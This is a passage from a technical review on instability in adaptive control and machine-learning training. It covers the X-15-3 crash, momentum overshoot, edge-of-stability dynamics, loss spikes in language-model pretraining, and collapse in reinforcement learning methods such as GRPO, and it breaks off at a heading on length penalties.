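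Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, showed more exactly when such a system fails. They assumed periodic signals, a plant that is stable when the parameters are fixed, and adaptation slow enough to separate the two time scales. The parameters then respond only to averages. With one parameter, adaptation is stable if

Σ (signal energy at frequency ω) · Re H(jω) > 0,

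and unstable if the sum is negative. H describes how the plant turns a parameter error into an output error, and its real part, Re H, is positive where the lag is below 90° and negative where it is between 90° and 270°. If Re H is 1 at a low frequency and −0.2 at a high one, the high-frequency part of the signal must carry more than five times the energy of the low-frequency part before adaptation fails. Åström's example in the first section, where the gain settled below a frequency of 4 and not above it, crosses a boundary of this kind.

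The old proofs required Re H to be positive at every frequency, which cannot be guaranteed for any plant with hidden lags. The new criterion requires only that the frequencies where Re H is positive dominate those where it is negative, and a designer who knows roughly where the negative ones lie can filter them out of the update. If the negative ones dominate, slower adaptation only delays the failure. Kokotovic and colleagues stress that this drift can occur even with persistently exciting signals and an arbitrarily small adaptive gain, so neither of these standard precautions is sufficient when the model omits part of the plant. The criterion holds only near a known pattern of operation and is of little use for predicting the behaviour of a system that starts far from one.

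Later work also supports Anderson's reply by showing that small changes to the update rule stabilise the original example. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, reran the example and reproduced the instability. He then added a term of strength ν that pulls the gains back towards zero, and calculated that in the limit of very fast adaptation the plant is stable for ν above 0.117. At ν = 0.426 the loop can tolerate a further lag of 45°. With the added term, however, the output no longer follows the reference model exactly. When choosing ν, Nguyen also had the plant's full equations, which the designer in Rohrs's example lacks.

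Rohrs and colleagues were right that the stability proofs for the algorithms of their time did not cover real plants, and that the unmodified update drifts under a persistent disturbance. But they never estimated the probability that they called high, and their example does not show that adaptive control in general is unusable.

### The loss of the X-15-3

Nguyen mentions in passing that instability of adaptive control contributed to the crash of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, but the record is more complicated. Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 when it crashed on 15 November 1967. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA study, says this was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system, and also the only one with advanced pilot displays. It went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The aircraft broke up and Adams died, so it made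 no difference what the controller might have done later.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances behind the X-15's anomalous behaviour by combining a nonlinear model of its motion in all six degrees of freedom with a detailed model of its adaptive controller, the MH-96. They also used the lessons of the programme to propose an adaptive design with a proof of correctness, and returned to the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). Their simulation links the anomalous behaviour to the interaction between the MH-96 and the aircraft. It does not show that adaptation alone caused the accident, because it starts from the circumstances of that flight, which included factors other than the controller.

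The official accident board put the pilot's actions first among the causes. It judged that Adams confused the roll and yaw indications and turned the aircraft 90° or more sideways at the start of re-entry, possibly because he misread a display, was distracted or had vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board's recommendations included a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. Neither of these concerned the adaptive controller. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* adds that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions, so his part in the accident is hard to separate from the aircraft's. When Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the accident for NASA in 2014, one of their aims was still to settle how the adaptive controller had failed.

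## Temporary growth of error in gradient-based training

Adaptive controllers can go wrong because the plant reacts while the parameters change. But errors can also grow temporarily without any plant, noise or unknown quantity, even under a fixed rule that provably brings them to zero. This happens in some methods for training neural networks. Network training also has instabilities of its own, which depend on the shape of the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

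### A convergent update that first amplifies the error

Suppose a learner has two errors, x and y, and each step changes them as follows:

- new x = 0.9·x + 5·y
- new y = 0.9·y

The update matrix has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). If the errors (x, y) start at (0, 1), then after t steps y is 0.9^t and x is 5t·0.9^(t−1). Both errors go to zero, because 0.9^(t−1) eventually shrinks faster than t grows. But x first climbs to about 19.4 at steps 9 and 10, and it doesn't fall below 1 until step 55.

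The standard test for convergence uses the matrix's eigenvalues. An *eigenvector* is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it does so. The errors go to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The eigenvalues determine the long-run rate of decay but not the height of the peak. Here both are 0.9, and they would still be 0.9 if the 5 were a 500, but x would then peak at about 1,940.

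The peak also depends on the angle between the eigenvectors, which is easier to see if the second 0.9 becomes 0.8. The eigenvectors are then (1, 0) and (50, −1), only about one degree apart. The start (0, 1) equals 50·(1, 0) minus (50, −1), a small difference between two long vectors. The first shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and the second by 0.8, so they stop cancelling, and x rises to about 13.5 at step 6 before decaying. In the original matrix, the two eigenvector directions coincide.

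A matrix is *non-normal* if it lacks a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. With such a set, long vectors cannot cancel in this way, and eigenvalues below 1 in size make the total error shrink at every step. Not every non-normal matrix causes growth. If the 5 in the example were below 0.19, the combined length of x and y would shrink at every step from any starting point.

The example also has a Lyapunov function, (x/27)² + y², which starts at 1 and falls at every step, so x can never exceed 27. As in model-reference control, one error can grow while the weighted sum falls, but here the matrix is known, so the bound can be calculated.

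The error is certain to shrink again only while the system stays linear. In fluid dynamics, such temporary growth can push a stable, smooth flow into turbulence, as Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović (2021) mention in *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms*.

### Overshoot in momentum methods

On a bowl-shaped loss, plain gradient descent with a suitable learning rate never moves further from the minimum. *Momentum* methods add a fraction of the previous step to each new one, which makes them much faster in the long run but lets them overshoot the minimum. Polyak's heavy-ball method uses the slope at the current point, while Nesterov's accelerated method uses the slope a little further along the direction of travel.

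The next position now depends on the last two positions, so each direction of the bowl has a two-by-two update matrix. Mohammadi and colleagues studied quadratic losses, with the parameters set for the fastest possible convergence. In the shallowest direction, the matrix then has one repeated eigenvalue, ρ, and a single eigenvector, as in the worked example. They compared the error at step t with the combined error of the two starting positions. In the worst case, the ratio is

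√((t − 1)²·ρ^(2t) + t²·ρ^(2t−2)),

where a growing factor again multiplies a shrinking power.

The height of the peak and the number of steps needed to reach it both grow as √κ, where κ, the *condition number*, is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. For κ = 1,000, the formula gives a worst-case peak of about 8 times the starting error at step 16 for heavy-ball, and about 14 times at step 27 for Nesterov's method. The worst-case heavy-ball error is back below its starting size at step 74 and below a thousandth of it by step 200. At step 200, plain gradient descent at its best learning rate still has two-thirds of the error left in its slowest direction. Momentum is therefore better for long runs, but it can do worse than plain gradient descent when a real-time system has time for only a few dozen steps.

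The worst case also requires particular starting positions. If the first two positions are equal, so that the optimiser starts at rest, Nesterov's method never moves further from the minimum than where it began, but heavy-ball can still overshoot. The result for Nesterov's method does not cover an optimiser already moving when the data change.

### The edge of stability

If the learning rate is too high, even plain gradient descent becomes unstable. On the curve λx²/2, the slope at x is λx, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)·x. When λ exceeds 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, and x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, landing further away each time. With η = 0.01, the threshold is λ = 200. At λ = 210 the multiplier is −1.1, so each step increases the distance from the minimum by 10% and the loss by 21%. On a true quadratic, this growth continues indefinitely.

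Researchers call a neural network's largest curvature in any direction its *sharpness*. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness while training networks on all their data at every step. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η. In one image classifier, trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

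Cohen and colleagues then trained a small network on 5,000 images with η = 0.01. After the sharpness crossed 2/η = 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. For about 200 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. It soon started to fall again, although a quadratic model predicts that it would diverge. From then on the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. They named this regime the *edge of stability*. Others had already reported parts of it, and Jastrzębski and colleagues had come close to conjecturing all of it in 2020.

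A lower learning rate postpones the instability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate so that the threshold rose from 200 to 300, the sharpness began to climb again and stopped only at the new threshold. A low enough rate avoids reaching the threshold at all, but one such run took 3,700 steps, while a faster run took 1,000. Momentum also changes the threshold, which at a momentum fraction of 0.9 is 3.8/η for heavy-ball but only about 1.36/η for Nesterov's method.

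### Why the oscillation stops growing

In 2023, Damian and colleagues explained the recovery by accounting for how sharpness varies with the weights, which a quadratic model leaves out. Suppose the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction with displacement x. The main part of the slope is proportional to x, so it changes sign at every swing and averages out. A smaller part equals x²/2 times the slope of the sharpness. Because x² is always positive, this part pushes the weights towards lower sharpness on every swing, and more strongly as the oscillation grows. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down. This mechanism, called *self-stabilisation*, resembles bursting in adaptive control, where large swings also produce the correction that ends them.

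A run can recover in this way only if it can move into a flatter region. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Its minima form a curved valley, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². With η = 0.95, a run that starts on a steep part sees its loss rise tenfold within two steps, then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just below the threshold of 2.11. The flattest minimum has curvature 2, so every minimum would be unstable with η above 1. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved why the final curvature lies so close to the threshold for another simple function.

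*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation for the average path of training, the *central flow*, instead of following each swing. The measured loss is approximately the loss on this path plus a contribution from the oscillation. The loss on the central flow never rises, so the network can be making steady progress while the measured loss jumps. At the threshold with η = 0.01, for example, an oscillation with a displacement of 0.05 adds about 0.25 to the measured loss without reversing any progress along the path.

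In experiments on several kinds of network, the equation accurately predicted long training paths. However, its derivation is informal, and because it describes an average, it does not predict when individual spikes occur. It also covers only training that uses all the data at every step. Practical training uses a random batch at each step, and sharpness then does not level off at any fixed value. Researchers still cannot explain why sharpness rises.

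### Loss spikes in language-model pretraining

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of text. The loss sometimes jumps and then falls back, which developers call a *loss spike*. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* leaves open whether these spikes come from the same mechanism as in the two-parameter model. Other proposed causes involve the optimiser, numbers inside the network that grow too large, and rounding errors.

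Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. This average lags behind sudden changes. If it keeps 95% of its old value at each step and the gradient jumps tenfold, the divisor at first grows only about 2.4-fold, so the update is roughly four times its usual size, ignoring Adam's separate smoothing of the gradient. *COPUS* (2026) reports spikes when the batch size and learning rate increased together during a run, and attributes them to this lag. All of the spikes passed within a few steps without intervention.

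Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters, had about 20 spikes in error during training. According to *COPUS*, its developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. They found that the same data caused no spike when they trained on it from a different checkpoint, so bad data alone could not be the cause.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that in smaller models trained at high learning rates, skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the tokens with the highest loss, as few as 0.2% of the total, removed the visible spikes but slowed learning. Adding adjustable scaling factors to the network's normalisation layers helped more, substantially reducing the fast spikes in all five pairs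 of runs that shared a seed.

Those networks could still fail later. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered efficient for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher learning rate rose and did not recover, which is a collapse in the strict sense. They call such a failure a *time-bomb spike*.

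They trace it to the *logits*, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for each possible next token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so minimising the loss does not correct a drift shared by all the logits. Adam can cause such a drift because it scales each parameter's update separately. The bursting controller had the same weakness, because its two estimates could drift together without affecting the output. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Just below 1,024, the 16-bit format common in training can represent only every fourth whole number, so logits of 1,000 and 1,001 become equal. A token that should be 2.7 times as likely as another then becomes equally likely.

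The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong because Chen and colleagues varied precision directly. In models with 28 million parameters, lower precision in the final layer made the failure happen earlier, while 32-bit precision prevented it for the whole run, even though the logits still grew. Using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam in that layer alone also prevented it. Whether rounding explains the spikes in much larger models is less certain.

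### What recent developers changed

The training of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, limited a different set of logits, those that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In a smaller trial with Muon, a newer optimiser, these attention logits exceeded 1,000. The developers then added a rule called QK-Clip. After each update, it checks the largest logit, S, in every attention head, a unit that computes one set of these logits. If S is above 100, the rule multiplies both weight matrices that produce it by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, the rule halves both matrices, which reduces the logit to 100. *Kimi K2* (2025), the developers' own account, reports no spike in 15.5 trillion tokens, but they did not train the full model without the rule for comparison.

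Kimi K2 is also a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another family of such models. Restarting their training from checkpoints did not stop spikes from returning. The developers found that spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the expert layers and that routing seemed to make these values worse. They limited the values directly. After a spike, they also rewound training a short way and temporarily chose experts using slightly older weights than those used for the rest of the computation. Training stayed stable, but they cannot fully explain why either measure works.

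*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another mixture-of-experts model, traces some unrecoverable spikes to rounding inside Muon. These spikes did not recur after the developers moved one calculation to a more precise 16-bit format, and the report mentions only one spike in the main run. The developers also ran tests with and without limits on the experts' internal values. The loss curves looked identical, but without limits the outputs of a few experts in the last layers grew explosively. The developers therefore now compare the largest expert output in each layer with the median.

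The most detailed counts come from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is unrelated to Kimi K2. *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. In the first phase of training the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, 83 spikes remained in the final model's history. Another 184 occurred on branches that the team discarded by returning to a checkpoint, though this total includes repeated attempts at the same stretch of training. These counts can't be compared with PaLM's 20 or Kimi K2's zero, because the detector also registers jumps as small as 0.89 to 1.07 in a single step.

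Restarting from a checkpoint shortly before a spike often failed. At around step 199,555, for example, the loss rose about twentyfold, to 18, and the team went back to step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within a few steps of it. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared later. The team restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000 got the run through. The checkpoints just before a spike were apparently already vulnerable, which agrees with what PaLM's developers found.

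The size of the gradient predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the team suspects that the gradient's rise was already part of the spike. The learning rate may matter more. In the six pretraining runs that held it constant, between 43% and 67% of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the smallest model's run, which lowered it gradually, the figure was 91%. The team suggests that the falling rate suppressed later spikes, although that model also differed in size and amount of training data.

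### Behaviour after the loss recovers

The length of a spike partly indicates its effect. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and barely affect performance, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores towards the level of random guessing. In the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest run, half of the spikes that remained in the history lasted four steps or fewer. On a discarded branch, however, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. It was still above normal 433 steps after the spike began, when the team ended the branch, so nobody can tell whether this was a slow transient or a collapse.

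When the loss does return to its old level, the model predicts a large body of text as well on average as it did before. Individual abilities could still have changed, since a slight decline on one task hardly affects the average. In the small model of *Copying Before Suppression*, such a change did not show in the overall loss. Self-stabilisation also leaves the weights in a flatter region than before the spike, where the model may behave differently even at the same loss.

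A spike in the loss does not by itself show lasting harm to the model. The central-flow analysis shows how the loss can jump while the average path keeps improving, and the Ling developers saw benchmark scores rise consistently through training once they skipped the updates that caused spikes and returned the data to later batches. To find out whether a particular spike changed a model's behaviour, a developer could train a second copy from a checkpoint before the spike, avoid the spike in that run, and compare the two copies on the same tasks, using several seeds to allow for chance differences.

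## Instability when a reinforcement learner generates its own data

The networks in the previous section learned from text or images collected in advance, so their performance did not affect which examples they saw next. In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses actions that determine which situations and rewards the learner observes, and those observations change the policy. A mistake in the policy therefore also changes the data that could correct it.

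Suppose a learner can choose between two actions, A and B, and B is better. A fixed dataset split evenly between them contains 500 examples of B in every thousand, however likely the learner is to choose B. If the learner instead collects its own data, and early bad luck lowers its probability of choosing B to 1%, it tries B only about ten times in its next thousand actions. At 0.01%, it takes 10,000 actions on average to try B once.

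A reinforcement learner corrects overestimates of an action's value more readily than underestimates. It often chooses actions it overrates and soon collects evidence against them, but it stops collecting evidence about actions it underrates, so those errors can last.

### When value estimates diverge

Many RL methods estimate a value function, and three common features of these methods can together make the estimates grow without limit. *Bootstrapping* means updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next state, without waiting for the actual total reward. *Function approximation* means that one set of parameters produces the values of many states, so an update for one state shifts the others. *Off-policy* learning uses data from a policy other than the one the learner is evaluating. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, called this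 combination the *deadly triad*.

Two states are enough to show the problem. Let the first state have the estimated value θ and the second 2θ, so that the second is always twice the first. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct answer is θ = 0. A discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The learner moves θ by a fraction α of the gap between the target, γ·2θ, and the current estimate, θ:

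new θ = θ + α(2γθ − θ) = θ · (1 + α(2γ − 1))

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies θ by 1.098, so θ is about 107 times as large after 50 updates. Each update moves the first state's value towards its target, but the states share θ, so the target moves almost twice as far in the same direction. A tenfold smaller α only slows the growth, so the same 107-fold increase takes about 480 updates. The matrix in the previous section also amplified errors, but those errors later decayed, whereas θ keeps growing indefinitely.

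Removing any one of the three features stops it:

- **Without off-policy data.** Suppose the second state ends the episode with a reward of zero. A learner that follows its own policy then visits the second state once for every visit to the first. The second state's error is 2θ, and its value changes twice as fast as θ, so its update multiplies θ by 1 − 4α = 0.6. The two updates together multiply θ by about 0.66, and θ shrinks.
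- **Without bootstrapping.** If the target is the actual total reward, which is zero, each update multiplies θ by 0.9.
- **Without shared parameters.** If each state has its own number, the first state's estimate approaches 0.99 times the second's and stops there.

The data need not match the policy exactly. θ still shrinks with one update of the second state for every five of the first, but not with one for every six. In this example the learner's own data keep θ from growing, because following the policy leads to the overrated state and reveals that its value is zero.

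*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why the backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded and Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample diverged. TD-Gammon bootstrapped and used function approximation, but it learned from its own games. Baird's counterexample had all three features. According to the survey, any two features are safe together. This claim is too strong for neural networks, because the guarantee for on-policy learning in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers only linear approximations.

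Learning can also diverge when the correct answer is easy to represent. In a two-state example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), 99% of the data come from one state. All true values are zero and θ = 0 represents them exactly, yet the update pushes θ away from zero. But the triad does not always prevent learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DQN, which has all three features, learned to play many Atari games. Baird proposed a method that is guaranteed to converge, though possibly to different values.

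### Why a small change to a policy can cost so much reward

A policy acts many times in a row, so even a small chance of error at each step compounds. Suppose a walking robot takes 1,000 steps per trial and has a 0.01% chance of falling at each one, so it finishes about 90% of trials. If an update raises that chance to 1%, it finishes about one trial in 23,000. A training loss that averages the negative logarithm of the probability of staying upright at each step rises by only about 0.01.

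*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found that in networks trained to imitate recorded behaviour, the loss around a trained policy was smooth and nearly linear, but the reward fluctuated enormously from one update to the next. Good and bad policies had very similar weights. These networks learned from fixed data, so the fluctuations were not caused by a learner generating its own data. When a learner does collect its own data, if an update makes the policy worse, that worse policy collects the next batch.

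Methods such as DQN add another source of sudden change because they pick the action with the highest estimated value. If two actions have values of 1.00 and 1.01, a change of 0.02 in one estimate can reverse the choice. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a handful of updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of states in a typical Atari setup. They consider high-variance updates to deep networks the most likely cause. They also suggest that this *policy churn* may help, since a learner whose choices keep changing tries more actions. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn can also do harm. An update shifts values it was not meant to change, which alters the policy, and the altered policy biases the next value update.

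The reward can also have a *cliff*, where it rises for a short distance along the gradient and then drops sharply. *Cliff Diving* (2022) found cliffs by plotting reward along the gradient at saved checkpoints, for example in Pong. To check that the cliffs were not an artefact of the plots, it compared how the training algorithm A2C performed at checkpoints with and without a cliff, and concluded that cliffs affect training.

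A sharp drop in performance does more damage to a learner that gathers its own data, because it also affects the data the learner collects next. Suppose an action is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, and the reward equals the action up to 1 and is zero above it. With the mean at 0.7, the expected reward is about 0.70, and the gradient points towards a higher mean. A step of 0.1 raises the expected reward to about 0.78. A step of 0.7 in the same direction moves the mean to 1.4, where only about one action in 32,000 gets any reward. The learner can still recover in principle, but nearly every batch it collects now contains only zeros, which don't show which way to move the mean.

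*Zero Collapse* (2026) studies this failure. A small learning rate does not prevent it, because the step also depends on the gradient's size, which may be large near the cliff. The paper's remedy is to adjust the learning rate so that the step in parameter space stays below a fixed length. With this rule, REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, kept a high reward for 1,000 epochs in all three seeds at every setting tested. However, whether the policy goes over the cliff depends on how far the probabilities of actions change, which the rule does not directly limit.

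Whether a run fails can depend on chance. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) trained learners that build a model of their environment. With identical code, training collapsed for five of eight random seeds on one task and for none on another. The loss on held-out data kept improving during the collapses. One seed ended with an average return of −31.9 on one type of graphics card and +157.6 on another, but the comparisons do not show which difference in the course of training was responsible.

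### How GRPO trains a language model

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common way of training language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. It repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
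4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for the others.
5. The updated model writes the next answers.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also *clips* its updates, so it stops rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a set range, often 20% either way. It needs no value function and so avoids bootstrapping, but the model still generates its own training data.

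The outcome varies with the model, the task and the algorithm. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), GRPO improved results on 17 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, mostly in two of the three models. The third, Nemotron-4B, lost 28.6% on one programming benchmark and 30.9% on another. *ProRetrieval* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write search programs. On shopping data, GRPO scored 0.809 at step 300, declined after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200. DAPO, a variant that allows larger increases in probability and selects more varied data, peaked at 0.808 and stayed stable. On email data, neither method collapsed.

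### Shrinking entropy

The *entropy* of a policy measures how evenly it spreads probability across its options. Eight equally likely options give 3 bits, and two give 1 bit. GRPO tends to reduce entropy because tokens that are already likely also tend to have high advantages, so the updates make them even more likely. The reductions compound because each new batch comes from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed (*ENVS*, 2026).

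The narrowing matters most for hard questions. If 5% of a model's answers to a question are correct, 56% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer. If the share of correct answers falls to 0.5%, only 8% of groups contain one, and the other 92% produce no learning signal.

The timing of the fall in entropy seems to matter more than its final level. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that runs with low entropy throughout performed worse, while a difference only in the final steps had little effect. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested a bonus for higher entropy at two sizes, one five times the other. The larger bonus prevented the early fall better and gave better test results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two remedies that act on particular tokens. Clip-Higher lets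 unlikely tokens gain more probability, and Clip-Cov limits updates for tokens with both high probability and high advantage.

Entropy can also rise out of control. When most answers in a group are wrong, updates mainly lower probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *R3L* that without enough correct answers to absorb the removed probability, it spreads over the whole vocabulary. They call this entropy collapse too, even though entropy rises. They counter it by multiplying the advantages of successful answers, and found that a factor of 3 worked well across their tasks.

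*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) traces training collapse mainly to answers that have negative advantages and that the model already considered likely before the update. Training stayed stable under its method, which discards all answers to which the model already assigns a very high probability. Discarding the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the stability did not come from training on less data.

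Entropy measures variation in wording as well as method, so a model may keep varying its wording after it has lost all but one way of solving a problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied this loss of methods in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. The accuracy of their Qwen and Phi models rose and then fell abruptly under five versions of GRPO, two of which penalised distance from a reference policy. They define a *strategy* as a set of answers whose probabilities rise or fall together under the same updates, and these sets roughly matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

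Under assumptions about the size of the updates, it can be proved that training concentrates on one strategy and that a model needs several to stay accurate. A fixed penalty provably cannot always prevent this concentration. For a KL penalty of strength β and two strategies that the reference policy finds equally likely, the better one's share at the optimum is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/β)), where Δ is its advantage in reward. The share is 52% when Δ is a tenth of β, 73% when they are equal, and 99.3% when Δ is five times β. A strong penalty can therefore preserve both strategies, but it limits improvement.

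Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has the model attempt each training question by several methods and keeps any one method from improving much faster than the others. Training stayed stable in both model families, and scores beat the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points in Qwen models and 11.5 in Phi models. Another language model wrote the suggested methods, so some of the gain may come from that model's ideas rather than the variety of methods.

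### When the model also supplies the reward

Checking answers for correctness gives the training loop a fixed standard, since a wrong answer stays wrong however often the model gives it. To save labelling, some methods skip this check and reward the model's most common answer instead. If 45% of the answers are the same wrong number and 35% are correct, these methods reward the wrong number. The model then gives that number more often in the next batch, which increases its lead.

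In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in this way on mathematics problems. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 61.5% to 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. Increasing the number of answers per question from 16 to 64 raised the best score from 75.2% to 79.2%, but delayed the collapse rather than preventing it. A larger sample identifies the majority answer more accurately but does not correct it when it is wrong.

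They prevented the collapse by adding votes from a second copy of the model, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's, and by discarding answers with unusually low entropy. With both changes, the final score was 79.75%, and training also remained stable in models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The slow copy supplies only a quarter of the votes, so it could not outvote a model that had already settled on a wrong answer. It probably helps earlier, by slowing the model's drift towards a wrong answer.

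### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

During reinforcement learning, developers usually run one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they perform the arithmetic in different orders and with different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The second program therefore trains the model on data from a slightly different policy, even when the developers intended on-policy training.

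*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) shows how two programs can give different results even if both store them in the same 16-bit format, BF16. One may round after every operation while the other rounds only at the end. BF16 cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256, so adding 1 to 256 and then subtracting 256 gives 0 in the first program and 1 in the second.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that the small difference between the trainer's and sampler's token probabilities grew during training. A constant small difference might be tolerable. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using 16 answers to each of 128 problems at every step. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation, over all tokens, of the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. They argue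 that the mismatch slightly changes what the updates optimise, and that the changed objective pushes the weights towards regions where the two sets of probabilities differ more.

They tested this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio, up to a cap. This removes the bias in the updates without changing the two programs' arithmetic. The mismatch grew more slowly, entropy fell more slowly and validation scores improved, which supports the explanation. But the mismatch still grew, so this bias cannot be the only cause.

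Tighter clipping made the mismatch grow faster, even though clipping is meant to make training safer. Dong and colleagues compared upper limits of 20%, 24% and 28% on the change in a token's probability. Even the tightest limit affected only about 0.35% of tokens at step 400. GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, did not show this growth. These results come from one mixture-of-experts model, and Dong and colleagues note that token-level clipping has kept training stable in many other settings.

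A more direct remedy is to remove the mismatch between the two programs. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format, virtually eliminates it. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers but spaces them eight times more finely. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) also describes recording which experts the sampler chose and making the trainer use the same ones.

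### Confused tool-call markers

Language models call outside tools, such as a flight-booking program, by writing special marker tokens around the request. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues trained two small models on 300 multi-step tool-use tasks. The reward was 1 if the whole interaction succeeded and 0 otherwise. With GRPO alone, the average test score fell from 3.5 to 0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 12.5 to 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B.

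Qwen2.5's outputs deteriorated gradually. At first, the model produced well-formed tool calls and ordinary replies. Then pieces of tool-call markup began to appear inside the replies. Eventually, most outputs consisted of the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

Hao and colleagues then tested the collapsed Qwen2.5 model on a different benchmark. It scored 0 with the prompt format used in training and 24.75 with another format, close to the original model's 26.0. The collapsed model had therefore kept most of its skill, and the training format triggered the failure. This conclusion holds only for single-step tasks, because both models scored 0 on the multi-step part in the new format.

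One remedy, supervised training on correct examples before RL, raised Qwen2.5's final score to 17.25, but Qwen3 still collapsed to 0. Hao and colleagues attribute this to an inconsistency in the prompts. Qwen3's prompt format includes an empty reasoning section when its reasoning mode is off, but the supervised examples omitted that section. A second remedy, mixing correct examples into the RL batches, helped neither model, and the final scores were 1.5 for Qwen2.5 and 0 for Qwen3.

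Alternating RL with supervised training on failed questions kept both models stable, with scores of 20.0 for Qwen2.5 and 23.25 for Qwen3. Adding written reflections on the errors raised Qwen2.5 to 25.75 but lowered Qwen3 to 19.5. In the unfamiliar prompt format, however, the two alternating methods scored only 8.75 and 12.0 with Qwen2.5, well below the collapsed model's 24.75.

### Penalties on length

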